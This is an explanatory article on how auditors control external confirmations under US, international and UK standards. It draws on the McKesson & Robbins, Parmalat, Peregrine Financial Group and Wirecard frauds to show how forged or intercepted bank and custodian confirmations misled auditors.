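# Auditor control of confirmations, electronic confirmation platforms, and their counterpart for checking AI agents

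## What an audit confirmation is and why the auditor must carry it

An audit confirmation is a written answer that an auditor obtains directly from an outside party, such as a bank or a customer, about a claim in the audited company's accounts. Suppose a furniture maker reports $2.4 million in a bank account. The auditor asks the bank in writing for the balance, and the bank writes back to the auditor. The furniture maker may have to give the bank permission to answer, but it should not handle either letter.

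A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which set out what the company owns and owes and what it earned. Lenders and shareholders rely on those statements but cannot check them themselves, so an independent accountant, the auditor, examines them and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) opens with the US profession's October 1939 description of the job. The auditor examines the company's records and supporting papers, obtains outside confirmations on certain matters, and asks managers and employees for explanations. Most of this work uses samples, because checking every transaction would cost more than most businesses could afford, and the auditor does not guarantee the result.

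Each line in the statements involves several claims, which auditors call assertions. Two matter most for confirmation. Existence is the claim that what the company has recorded is real, for example that the $2.4 million was in the account at year end. Completeness is the claim that the company has left nothing real out, for example that no bank loan is missing from its books. To test existence, an auditor starts with an entry in the books and looks outside them for the item recorded. Completeness is harder to test because the auditor is looking for something that isn't in the books. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Examples in its confirmation standard, *AS 2310* (2023), pair existence with cash, customer debts and investments, and completeness with borrowings and unpaid supplier bills. If the auditor asks the bank only "is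 the balance $2.4 million?", the answer bears on existence only. To find missing loans, the auditor has to ask the bank what the company owes it.

### One bank letter, two routes

Auditors rank evidence by its source and by how it reached them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the general US standard on audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from the company's internal sources alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and an original document is more reliable than a copy.

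A bank letter can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The bank might post its letter about the $2.4 million directly to the auditor, or it might post the same letter to the furniture maker's finance director, who puts it in a folder and gives the folder to the auditor. The wording and letterhead are identical, but in the second case the finance director could have changed a digit or forged the whole letter. The letter is outside evidence only if it really came from the bank, and the auditor cannot tell that by looking at it. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. A forged bank letter was enough to support billions of euros of nonexistent cash at Parmalat, the Italian dairy group that collapsed in 2003.

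An auditor may still use outside documents that the company passes on, but this takes more work. For electronic files, the PCAOB requires the auditor to find out where the company got the information and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test either whether the company changed anything or the company's controls over its handling. This rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

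Receiving a response directly does not prove that it is true. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, warns in its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) that every response, whether paper or electronic, carries some risk of interception, alteration or fraud. Direct receipt removes the easiest opportunities for these, which are those of the company under audit.

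### The working vocabulary

The furniture maker can supply the examples. Besides its cash, its books show $60,000 due from a hotel.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Written evidence that the auditor obtains directly from an outside party, in answer to the auditor's own request | The bank writes to the auditor that the account held $2.4 million on December 31 |
| Confirming party | The outside person or organisation that the auditor asks | The bank, or the hotel |
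| Positive request | A request for a reply in every case | "Did you owe $60,000 on December 31? Please answer yes or no." |
| Blank form | A positive request that leaves out the figure | "How much did you owe on December 31?" |
| Negative request | A request for a reply only if the confirming party disagrees | "The books show that you owed $60,000. Write to us only if this is wrong." |
| Exception | A difference between the confirming party's answer and the company's records | The hotel replies that it owed $45,000 |
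| Nonresponse | No usable written reply reaches the auditor directly | The hotel never writes, or its manager agrees to the figure by telephone and leaves it at that |

The type of request affects how reliable a reply is. If the letter already contains the figure, a busy clerk at the hotel can sign it without opening the ledger. With a blank form, the clerk has to look the figure up, or at least has nothing to copy. The PCAOB notes that blank forms take more effort to complete, so fewer people may reply. For each item without a reply, the auditor then needs to perform other tests, called alternative procedures, such as checking whether the hotel later paid the bill.

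Negative requests are the weakest kind, because silence may mean that the hotel agrees or that it threw the letter away. The PCAOB does not accept them as sufficient evidence on their own, and the FRC text prohibits them in UK audits.

In the telephone example, the manager gave an answer, but the call left the auditor with no document from the confirming party. The PCAOB counts an oral answer alone as a nonresponse. A written reply sent to the company also counts as a nonresponse if the auditor asks the confirming party to resend it directly to the auditor and receives nothing.

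### Where the company could interfere

The confirmation channel is the route a confirmation takes, from choosing what to ask about to receiving the answer. A company that wants a false answer, or no answer, could interfere with it at five points.

1. The item. The company steers the auditor away from a balance that would not stand up, perhaps by asking that certain customers be left in peace.
2. The address. The company supplies contact details that lead to an accomplice, or to a firm that exists only on letterhead.
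3. The sending. Company staff offer to post the requests, and then alter them or lose them.
4. The reply. The answer passes through the company's hands before the auditor sees it, or someone writes a false one in the confirming party's name.
5. The outside record. Request and reply travel untouched, but the record behind the reply is false, because the confirming party is in on the scheme or simply repeats what the company told it.

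The auditor can control the first four. The PCAOB requires the auditor to select the items, check the addresses, send the requests and receive the replies. The international standard, which Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB) follows in its own text, gives the auditor much the same duties. The auditor has no control over the outside record, such as a bank's ledger, or over a supplier's honesty, and can only choose carefully whom to ask and compare the answer with other evidence.

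### McKesson & Robbins

The fraud that made confirmation a standard procedure in the United States depended on the item, the address and the outside record. McKesson & Robbins was a drug company with shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under assumed names. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reported on the case in December 1940, and its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) reprint the summary. The company had reported assets of more than $87 million as of the end of 1937. About $19 million of that did not exist: $10 million of inventory, $9 million of customer debts and $75,000 of cash.

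The invented part of the business was a foreign trade in crude drugs. On paper, five Canadian suppliers sold the drugs to McKesson and kept them in their own warehouses. An agency called W. W. Smith & Company sold them to foreign buyers, and a Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, handled the money. All seven firms were fictitious or fronts, and one brother, Arthur Musica, ran their offices, mailing addresses and bank accounts. For some years, real money also moved through the scheme. The accountant for the company's trustee calculated that about $24.8 million left the McKesson companies and all but $2.9 million came back, much of it disguised as payments from customers.

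The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., did use confirmation. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) summarised their testimony at the SEC's hearings in a confidential letter to its members. The auditors had obtained written statements from the five suppliers of how much McKesson inventory each one held, mailed directly to the auditors' own offices. But a Musica brother was managing the suppliers' mail, so the statements could be forged without anyone at McKesson handling them. Confirming the bank balance gave no better protection, and the SEC concluded that auditors who meet such unknown agents must establish their reliability by completely independent methods.

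The auditors did not write to the customers. The crude-drug trade accounted for more than 700 customer balances at the end of 1937. According to the American Institute of Accountants, the auditors discussed the idea with the president, who asked them not to do it. Baxter (1999) recounts in *McKesson & Robbins* that Price Waterhouse had already agreed, when it took on the audit in 1924, not to physically inspect stock or write to debtors. The auditors also thought writing to customers was unnecessary because the accounts looked to be in excellent condition, large payments had arrived after the year end, and W. W. Smith had guaranteed losses up to $900,000.

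All of that assurance came from documents the conspirators had produced. The foreign customers were real firms, but they had never done this kind of business with McKesson. A letter to a customer's real address would probably have brought back a denial, and this was the only kind of letter the president asked the auditors not to send.

The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, but the auditors spent about 97 percent of their time on the parts of the company where there was no fraud. The SEC thought that if the same staff had checked every transaction, they would only have seen more fictitious documents of the same kind. Price Waterhouse argued that no practical audit could be expected to catch a conspiracy led by the chief executive. The SEC disagreed. It accepted that the firm had broadly done what the profession then considered mandatory, but faulted its lack of vigilance and held that regular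 inspection of stock and confirmation of customer debts should have exposed the overstatement.

### From the 1939 rule to today's standards

PCAOB (2023) traces confirmation to Robert Montgomery's auditing treatise of 1912, which covered confirming bank deposits, customer debts and notes payable on demand. Before 1939, however, auditors usually wrote to debtors only by arrangement with the client, or when they thought a particular case called for it. In October 1939, while the SEC was still working on its report, the American Institute of Accountants issued a statement that made confirming receivables (the sums customers owe) directly with debtors a generally accepted procedure. This applied wherever confirmation was practicable and reasonable and the receivables were a significant part of the company's assets. The auditor, no longer the client, was to decide how many debtors to ask and when.

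The same statement dealt with stock in outside warehouses, the arrangement that the Musicas had faked. A written confirmation from the warehouse was enough for small amounts. Where the stock was a significant part of the assets, the auditor had to make further inquiries, which implies that a custodian's letter could not be relied on without checking the custodian.

According to the PCAOB, from 1942 until the early 1970s auditors had to disclose in their reports when they had not confirmed receivables. In 1991 the institute's successor, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), adopted a full standard on the confirmation process, AU 330. Congress later created the PCAOB, which adopted the AICPA's existing standards, including AU 330, as its interim rules in April 2003. The presumption in AU 330 still covered only receivables. Many large audit firms had their own policies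 recommending or requiring that auditors confirm cash, but the PCAOB's confirmation standard did neither until the board rewrote it in 2023.

That rewritten standard, AS 2310, governs audits under PCAOB rules for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The PCAOB oversees audits of US public companies and of brokers and dealers registered with the SEC (PCAOB, 2021). Other US audits, mainly those of private companies, follow a separate AICPA standard, which *SAS 150* (2026) amended in July 2026. The amendment requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties unless certain conditions exist. It applies to audits of periods ending on or after December 15, 2028 (Deloitte, *AICPA Releases Standard on External Confirmations*, 2026).

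Outside the United States, the main standard on confirmation is ISA 505. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing standards for use across countries, is responsible for it. ISA 505 governs audits under the international standards, often through a national version. The AUASB version is written so that an auditor who complies with it also complies with ISA 505. The FRC has added its own rules, such as the ban on negative requests.

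ISA 505 is due for replacement. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board discussed a first full draft of the new version in September 2026 and planned to review a text for public comment in December. If the board approves that text, consultation is due to open in February 2027. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standard for the first quarter of 2028.

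## How false bank confirmations reached the auditors of Parmalat, Peregrine and Wirecard

Most of the assets that the Musicas invented at McKesson & Robbins were inventory and customer debts. Several later frauds relied on invented cash, which should be the easiest asset to confirm because the bank knows the balance. The auditors of Parmalat, Peregrine Financial Group, Wirecard and the Indian software company Satyam, whose chairman confessed to fraud in 2009, all had written evidence that the cash existed, but almost none of it came from a bank.

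### Parmalat

Parmalat was an Italian dairy group with some 36,000 employees in more than thirty countries. In 2003 its books showed €4.2 billion of cash and similar assets, according to Storelli, in *Corporate Governance Failures*. Nearly all of this supposedly belonged to Bonlat Financing Corporation, a Cayman Islands subsidiary that claimed to hold €3.95 billion of cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. Neither the account nor the assets existed, according to the SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, a summary of the fraud charges the agency brought in December 2003.

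Italian law required Parmalat to change its lead auditor in 1999. By 2003 Deloitte & Touche was the lead auditor, but the previous firm, Grant Thornton, still audited some subsidiaries, including Bonlat. American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal*, from January 2004, gives the fullest early account of how Grant Thornton came to believe the money existed.

1. Bonlat told Grant Thornton that it had three accounts at Bank of America and authorised the auditors to verify them.
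2. Grant Thornton reportedly prepared a request to the bank.
3. Either Grant Thornton posted the request or it let the Parmalat unit do so. American Banker could not establish which.
4. About three months later a reply surfaced, dated March 6, 2003, on Bank of America stationery. It listed a demand deposit of $336 million, a securities deposit of $849 million and another securities deposit of $3.54 billion.

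The letter bore the signature of an employee in the New York office that had supposedly received the request. She denied signing it. The bank said that it had never received the request and that the accounts had never existed.

Somebody forged the bank's reply, and the request probably never reached the bank. A bank asked about accounts it has never heard of would normally say so, and nothing suggests that Grant Thornton got such an answer in early 2003. If Bonlat's staff posted the request, they could have thrown it away. If the auditors posted it, then it went to the wrong address, or it got lost, or the bank was mistaken about not receiving it. The SEC's charges describe the confirmation as forged but don't trace the request. When Parmalat disclosed the shortfall, Just Food reported that it was still unclear who had prepared the document.

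According to the SEC, Bonlat's auditors relied on the false confirmation letter when they certified its 2002 accounts. Bonlat's figures then went into the group's consolidated accounts for 2002 and the first half of 2003. Parmalat showed those accounts to American investors when it tried to sell them $100 million of notes between August and November 2003. Anyone relying on the group accounts was therefore relying on a letter collected by a subsidiary's auditors.

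Parmalat's borrowing also cast doubt on the cash. American Banker asked why a company with so much cash had needed to issue $5 billion of bonds over several years. Consob, the Italian markets regulator, also asked about the cash, starting with the company itself. Parmalat answered on November 10, 2003, according to *Cassazione penale sez. V 20 luglio 2011* (2011), a judgment of the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court.

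Grant Thornton then wrote to Bank of America. Storelli said it did so under pressure from Consob. The bank replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the March document was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. Grant Thornton had supposedly made much the same inquiry a year earlier, but the bank had not received it.

Sources disagree about when the bank's denial arrived. Storelli, citing an Italian newspaper article from a year later, says the bank sent Grant Thornton a three-line fax on December 9. Parmalat announced the shortfall on December 19, and the next day l'Unità (2003) reported the bank's denial as news. Grant Thornton said it had informed Consob and the Italian prosecutors immediately after hearing from the bank. If Storelli's date is right and Grant Thornton acted as it said, the authorities knew ten days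 before investors did. That is possible, but a date closer to December 19 would fit the newspaper reports better.

Parmalat's own leaders knew by December 9 that cash was missing. The SEC alleged that the chairman and his son, a senior executive, met a New York investment firm that day to discuss a buyout. When one of the firm's representatives remarked on how much cash the accounts showed, the son replied that the money was not there and that Parmalat really had only €500 million.

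### Peregrine Financial Group

At Peregrine the auditor did post the request herself, and it still went to the man who was stealing the money.

Peregrine, which also traded as PFGBest, was a futures broker run from Cedar Falls, Iowa. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and customers who trade these contracts deposit money with their broker as security. US law requires the broker to keep those deposits separate from its own money, in customer segregated accounts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal agency, supervised Peregrine, as did the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory organisation, which audited the firm regularly. An outside accountant audited Peregrine's financial statements.

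Peregrine's founder and chief executive, Russell Wasendorf Sr., kept the main segregated account at U.S. Bank. In 2012 he pleaded guilty to embezzling $215.5 million from more than 13,000 customers over twenty years. The CFTC later sued the bank over its handling of the account. *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. US Bank, NA*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of Iowa, sets out the undisputed facts.

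Wasendorf opened a post office box in Cedar Falls, P.O. Box 706, and early in the fraud forged a bank statement that gave the box as the bank's address. He apparently sent the statement to both regulators. When they later wrote to the bank to confirm balances, their letters came to him. He altered bank statements with Photoshop and an inkjet printer and sent back what the regulators expected to see. Peregrine eventually claimed to hold more than $200 million in the account. According to the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), the account's balance from May 2005 averaged about $15.7 million and never exceeded $54 million.

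A post office box was a weak clue because banks holding customer funds often use such boxes to manage the volume of confirmation requests, as the NFA's president told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012). The NFA had taken the address from a letter in which the bank supposedly acknowledged that the account held customer money. That letter was also forged, so the NFA was checking one of Wasendorf's documents by writing to an address it had found on another.

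The outside accountant, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, practised alone. According to the CFTC (2013), Peregrine's accounting staff prepared her request to confirm the balance, decided who should receive it and gave it to her with an envelope. She posted it to the box. Wasendorf filled in the false balance, forged a bank employee's signature and returned the form.

Of the five points in the channel, Veraja-Snelling controlled only the sending. The accounting staff gave her the wrong address for the bank, so she did not control the reply either. The staff may not have known about the scheme. In the statement he left in July 2012, Wasendorf wrote that bank statements always came directly to him, and that he made counterfeits within hours and passed those to the accounting department. Staff who copied the bank's address from the papers in their files could have given her the wrong one in good faith.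 The CFTC found that she lacked the expertise for the audit and had not carried it out to professional standards, and it permanently barred her from practising before it.

The NFA and the accountant both wrote to the same post office box, so having two checkers gave no extra protection. The NFA's emergency notice of July 2012, reproduced in Finance Magnates' *NFA publishes MRA action against PFG*, lists confirmed balances of about $207 million for February 2010 and $218 million for March 2011. The real balance was under $10 million in both months. If the NFA and the accountant had compared their confirmations, they would probably have found that the two sets agreed and been reassured.

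In January 2008 Wasendorf also instructed U.S. Bank not to allow any balance confirmations on the account, and in October 2009 he asked it to direct all inquiries to two named managers. He told the bank more than once that he wanted to know if anybody asked questions. One of the two managers, Hope Timmerman, later testified that he was more persistent about this than other clients, but she had never asked him why. The bank might therefore have refused a request sent to the branch's real address, or telephoned Wasendorf about it.

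### The genuine reply of May 2011

The true balance reached the NFA once, during its 2011 audit of Peregrine. Peregrine's compliance officer, who knew nothing of the fraud, asked Timmerman to confirm the balance. On May 13 Timmerman emailed the NFA a completed form showing $7,181,336.36, while Peregrine had been reporting more than $200 million.

Wasendorf heard about it from either the compliance officer or Timmerman. He told Timmerman that there had been a mistake in the confirmation and asked for a copy of the form, which she gave him. On the next business day he sent the NFA a "corrected" version that showed a balance of $218,650,550.96 and carried her forged signature. The NFA accepted it without further investigation, according to the court's statement of uncontested facts.

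Other versions differ in detail. In the CFTC's complaint, it was Timmerman who told Wasendorf about the form. Wasendorf's son, Peregrine's president, claimed in a lawsuit against the bank that the second figure was $221 million and came from someone posing as the bank employee. The bank called the suit entirely without merit, as Insurance Journal (2012) reported. According to Accounting Today's *The End of a 20-Year-Old Fraud*, the NFA's auditors took the discrepancy to Peregrine's management, after which a fax arrived on the bank's letterhead. That would be a more serious lapse than inattention, because the auditors would have seen the gap and asked the wrong party to explain it. The court's version deserves more weight because both sides in a hard-fought case accepted it.

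The NFA hired Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm, to find out what had gone wrong. The firm reviewed more than 190,000 documents and interviewed 32 people, including Wasendorf. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update*, a blog post by a brokerage sharply critical of the NFA, summarises the findings about the events of May 2011. The field supervisor did not compare the balance on the bank's form with the figure in Peregrine's documents. The staff auditor who handled the form accepted the corrected copy, assumed the supervisor would deal with it, and never raised it with anyone more senior. Of the 23 NFA employees who worked on Peregrine audits between 1995 and 2012, 18 had come straight from college. One person told the investigators the audits were "essentially a paper exercise".

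The same review was less critical of the audits overall. In a passage that the NFA's leaders quoted, it found that staff had generally done competent work and carried out the required steps, while Wasendorf supplied convincing forgeries. Both findings can be true, because the required steps included getting a confirmation, and by mid-May the file contained one that matched Peregrine's books.

The genuine form gave the branch's address as P.O. Box 706, and Timmerman returned it with that address unchanged. Someone at the bank who noticed the address could have exposed the box a year earlier. The NFA had no reason to question it, since it was the address the NFA already had.

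The NFA also did not call the bank to ask which form was right. According to Accounting Today, senators asked about this at the August 2012 hearing, and the regulator answered that a telephone call is a lower form of evidence than a written confirmation. That ranking is correct, but the NFA already had two written answers, one figure about thirty times the other, and needed to know which the bank had sent. It could very likely have found out by calling the branch on a number not taken from Peregrine's papers. An earlier post by RCM Alternatives quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that investigators believed the correcting fax came from a number Wasendorf controlled, so calling the sender back would not have helped.

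The events of May 2011 also show that a true reply can lose its effect after it arrives. The item was right and the bank answered the NFA directly, but the NFA let a second reply replace the first without checking who had sent it. In a narrow sense, the genuine reply had the less orthodox origin, because an employee of the audited firm had requested it. The request reached a real banker only because the employee asked Timmerman in person and so avoided the box.

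### How the fraud came out in July 2012

Fourteen months later the NFA was replacing posted bank confirmation forms with Confirmation.com, an electronic platform that passes requests and replies between auditors and banks. Peregrine had to authorise its bank to answer through the platform, and Wasendorf did so on Sunday, July 8, 2012. On Monday he attempted suicide and left a signed confession. The regulator and the platform's founder both linked the change to the fraud's exposure, but their accounts differed.

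Roth's testimony gives the regulator's account. The NFA began its examination in mid-June, told Peregrine's staff about the new method during the audit, and finished entering the data in the first week of July. Wasendorf had received the authorisation form a week before he returned it. On July 9 Peregrine told the NFA and the CFTC about the suicide attempt. On a conference call, the two regulators told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put the manager on the line. Peregrine had reported about $380 million of customer money as of the previous Friday, with just over half of it at U.S. Bank. The manager said the account there held about $5 million. The regulators then asked about the dates covered by the 2010 and 2011 confirmations, and the manager said those balances had been inflated too.

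Brian Fox, the platform's founder, writes in *Confirmation.com's Role Uncovering the PFGBest Fraud* (2012) that Wasendorf "adamantly resisted" the electronic method for months before relenting on July 8. By his account, the NFA began receiving confirmations through the platform within 24 hours. They showed a balance of about $6 million on December 31, 2011, compared with about $220 million on the bank statement.

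The two balances are for different dates, so they do not conflict. The accounts do differ on how long Wasendorf resisted and on what first gave the regulators the true figure. Roth described only the call, with no electronic reply. An unnamed source in Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*, a Reuters story from that week, said the resistance had begun to make the NFA suspicious, which supports Fox's account of it. The CFTC's court filing is closer to Roth's account of the discovery. As the CFTC (2012) summarised it, NFA staff received information after the suicide attempt that bank records might be false.

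Both men had an interest in their own versions, since Roth was defending an organisation that had missed the fraud for years and Fox was selling the platform. The safest reading is that the new channel threatened Wasendorf because it reached the bank without passing through his post office box, and that he confessed before the bank's reply could expose him. The platform may then have confirmed the shortfall within a day, but the evidence doesn't establish that an electronic reply first revealed it.

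Sources also disagree about who deserves credit for the change of method. Accounting Today reports, citing Fox, that the NFA first contacted his company in mid-2011. RCM Alternatives cites the Berkeley report, in which an NFA director recalled that Bank of America had stopped accepting paper requests some time after 2008. On that account, the banks were already pushing the regulator towards the method that would have caught Wasendorf sooner.

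After Peregrine collapsed, the NFA arranged electronic confirmation of every customer segregated bank account held by its member brokers and proposed a rule that would let regulators view the balances online directly. A court sentenced Wasendorf to fifty years in prison.

### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It reported large profits from business that partner firms in Asia supposedly handled for it. It said that a trustee held the proceeds on its behalf in bank accounts, so the bank's customer would have been the trustee rather than Wirecard.

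EY audited Wirecard, which was supposed to have up to €1 billion at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. On June 26, 2020, the *Financial Times* reported, citing people with first-hand knowledge, that EY had not asked OCBC to confirm the balances for 2016 to 2018. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself.

By that account, EY lost control of the confirmation when it asked the trustee instead of OCBC. Even an authentic letter from a trustee is only the trustee's word about what a bank holds. EY lacked a direct statement from OCBC of what was in the accounts. It might have needed the trustee's permission to get one, as an auditor ordinarily needs a client's, and a refusal would have been informative. The screenshots were weaker evidence still, since anyone with basic software can alter one.

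Price Waterhouse had relied on custodians' letters in much the same way at McKesson & Robbins, and the American auditing profession had tightened its rules on such letters in 1939.

Wirecard later said that the money had moved to a new trustee and to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. While EY was auditing the 2019 accounts, it received documents that appeared to show the balances there. In June 2020 both banks said that the documents were not theirs and that Wirecard was not their client. The problem was in the reply the auditor received, much as it had been at Parmalat.

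On June 18 Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of its total assets. Four days later the company said that the money probably did not exist, and on June 25 it filed for insolvency. EY called it an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and argued that even very thorough audits may not uncover such collusion. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the 2019 audit, when the auditors faced forged documents in the banks' names, but less so for the three years before, if the *Financial Times* is right that EY never asked OCBC about the cash.

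## Preparing, addressing and sending a confirmation request

Peregrine's accountant mailed her confirmation request to the wrong address, and according to the *Financial Times*, EY went three years without asking Wirecard's Singapore bank to confirm the company's balances. Auditing standards try to prevent such failures by requiring the auditor to decide what to ask about, how to word the question, whom to ask and where to write, and then to send the request without letting the company handle it.

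The US rules are in the PCAOB's AS 2310, mainly in paragraphs .08 to .17. The international rules are in paragraph 7 of ISA 505, which the AUASB follows in its own text. The requirements in ISA 505 use the word "shall", while those in AS 2310 use "should". Under PCAOB rules, "should" is still binding unless the auditor can show that another course was enough to meet the standard's objective.

| Step | AS 2310 | ISA 505 |
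|---|---|---|
| Whether to confirm | Confirm significant cash and receivables, or read the outside party's records directly (.24) | Consider confirming (this duty is in a companion standard, ISA 330) |
| What to ask | Identify the information to verify or, with a blank form, to obtain (.08) | Determine the information to confirm or request (7a) |
| Whom to ask | Choose a party who knows the matter, and consider anything known about its willingness and bias (.09, .10) | Select the appropriate party (7b) |
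| Where to write | Determine that the address is right (.09) | Do the same, and give return details that bring the reply straight to the auditor (7c) |
| Sending | Send the request directly to the confirming party (.15, .16) | Send the request and any follow-up (7d) |
| Negative requests on their own | Never sufficient (.12) | Allowed if four conditions all hold (15) |

### When to confirm, and which items

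The PCAOB presumes that the auditor will confirm receivables and cash held by third parties. The presumption applies only to significant accounts, which are those with a reasonable possibility of an error large enough to matter to the financial statements. Third parties include money transfer businesses as well as banks. Instead of sending a request, the auditor can read the outside party's own records, for instance on a bank's secure website with a login the bank has issued.

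The auditor can write to only some of the company's banks and customers. For cash, the selection should reflect how the company manages its money. The PCAOB suggests selecting accounts with large balances, accounts with many transactions, and accounts opened or closed during the year. Selecting by year-end balance alone would miss a closed account, even if a lot of money had passed through it.

The company normally produces the list from which the auditor selects items to confirm, and other PCAOB rules require the auditor to test whether that list is accurate and complete. A sample cannot include a bank account the company left off the list. For the same reason, an auditor writing to a bank about cash should consider also asking about loans, credit lines and guarantees. The auditor should also consider confirming the terms of a complex or unusual deal that carries a significant risk, such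 as a sale with an unwritten side agreement.

ISA 505 contains no presumption that auditors will send confirmation requests. The IAASB's *Proposed Revised and Redrafted International Standard on Auditing ISA 505, External Confirmations* (2007) gives five reasons for leaving it out. Requiring requests would imply that confirmation always produces relevant and reliable evidence, which research and experience had not borne out. It would conflict with ISA 330, under which auditors choose their tests to suit the risks they have found. The quality of a reply also depends on how much care the confirming party takes, which the auditor cannot control. Auditors would have to send requests even when they expected no reply or an unreliable one. Finally, an international rule would need exceptions for local law and practice.

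The IAASB's 2007 draft did not require auditors to consider confirmation, because the board thought other standards already implied it. Most respondents agreed, but a significant minority thought the omission would play down confirmation, and some wanted a rebuttable presumption that auditors would confirm bank balances and receivables. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008), the board then added a duty to consider confirmation to ISA 330 but still rejected the presumption. It thought that confirmation would be ineffective in many circumstances and that rebutting a presumption would create a documentation burden. The documentation argument is weak for cash, because the auditor would just need to write a note explaining why they had not asked the bank.

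American audit firms raised similar objections to the PCAOB's proposal of December 2022. The proposal required auditors to confirm cash without exception and let them skip confirming receivables only if other tests would be at least as persuasive. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the auditors of US public companies, argued that such fixed requirements promote a "checklist" mentality. It gave the example of a utility with many small customer balances, prompt payment and effective controls. The auditor would have to write to customers, write again to those who had not answered, and then match later payments to invoices, which the auditor could have done at the start. It also said that response rates were already falling and that worries about cybersecurity might lower them further.

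The PCAOB kept the presumption but made it easier to satisfy. It let auditors read records directly as an alternative for both cash and receivables. For receivables, it also let auditors skip confirmation if, in their experience, customers do not reply. The auditor must then use evidence the company received from outside, such as customers' later payments or a carrier's shipping documents, and record the reasons. If the risk is significant, the auditor must also tell the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. The PCAOB accepted that response rates had historically been low in healthcare and utilities, and that some large retailers and defence contractors have a policy of not replying.

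The utility's auditor can therefore probably skip the confirmation letters, but only because the customers would not answer them. Low risk was one of the grounds for an exception under the old standard, but the new standard removed that ground. Some investor groups wanted an even narrower exception that applied only where other tests would give more persuasive evidence than confirmation.

For receivables, the two standards will often lead to similar work. They differ more over cash, and the frauds at Parmalat, Peregrine and Wirecard support the American rule, because a bank knows the balance and usually has a routine for answering auditors. The PCAOB cited the *Financial Times* report on Wirecard when it explained why the standard needed strengthening. But a presumption only leads the auditor to request confirmation. Peregrine's accountant sent a request and Parmalat's auditors reportedly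 prepared one, and both received forged replies.

### Blank, pre-filled and negative requests

Neither standard prescribes a format. Guidance in the FRC text, most of which comes from ISA 505, tells the auditor to consider which assertion the request should test and whether the confirming party can answer the question as worded. The furniture maker's hotel customer, for example, might be able to look up a single invoice but not the total it owed on December 31.

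An auditor who uses a blank form accepts fewer replies in the hope of getting more careful ones. In its 2022 proposal, the PCAOB described blank forms as generally more reliable and did not mention the lower response rate. After several commenters objected, it restored the old standard's warning about response rates, and in the final text it states only that a blank form "may" provide more reliable evidence. Another commenter feared that fraudsters would send fake blank forms to get people's bank details. Many companies already tell their customers not to answer unexpected messages about their accounts, so a genuine blank form may look like a scam.

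The standard lets the auditor choose between a blank form and a pre-filled request. A blank form adds little work when the auditor is asking one bank about one large balance, because the bank has to consult its records anyway. If the auditor is writing to two hundred small customers, most may not answer a blank form, so a pre-filled request may be better.

The old AS 2310 let auditors use negative requests when risk was low, the balances were small and numerous, and the auditor had no reason to think recipients would ignore the letter. Auditors had to consider adding other tests but did not have to perform them. PCAOB inspectors found auditors using negative requests without having assessed the risk as low. The new standard allows negative requests only alongside other tests. It gives examples of when the combination may be enough, such as when the account consists of many small, similar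 items or when the auditor has good reason to expect few disagreements.

ISA 505 still lets auditors rely on negative requests alone if four conditions hold. The auditor must have assessed the risk as low and tested the relevant controls, must expect very few exceptions, and must know of nothing that would make recipients ignore the request. The items must also be numerous, small and similar. The IAASB reasoned that a standard should help auditors understand a test's limits rather than forbid the test just because it provides limited evidence. Some respondents had called the conditions too loose and others too strict, so the board kept them and tidied the wording.

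UK auditors do not always seem to understand those limits. According to the FRC's *External Confirmations (Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment)* (2023), auditors in some enforcement cases had relied on negative requests when the recipient was unlikely to reply even if something was wrong. The FRC therefore banned negative requests, and all nine respondents to its consultation agreed. Auditors can still use them for loans between companies in the same group, because those replies come from inside the group.

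Negative requests work best when the recipient would lose money by staying silent. The PCAOB notes that auditors have mostly used them to test whether a bank has recorded all it owes its depositors. A depositor whose recorded balance is too low has a good reason to write back. Negative requests are almost useless for detecting invented customers. If a letter goes to a customer that does not exist, or to an address that the fraudster controls, the auditor would take the lack of a reply for agreement, unless the post office returns the letter.

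### Choosing the party and checking the address

The confirming party has to know the answer. ISA 505's guidance gives the example of a bank official familiar with the transactions. One commenter wanted the PCAOB to require auditors to write to a named individual, but the PCAOB refused because auditors often have little or no contact with staff at the organisations they write to. An auditor who suspects fraud may still choose to write to a particular person.

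A party that knows the answer may have reasons not to give it honestly. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider anything they learn about a party's motives, willingness to reply or independence from the company, including where the information came from. For example, managers who say that a supplier is unlikely to reply may be trying to hide how much the company owes that supplier. The PCAOB's staff also warned auditors in 2011 that an audited company may be able to push a confirming party's staff into falsifying the answer if the company is that party's only customer, or a major one.

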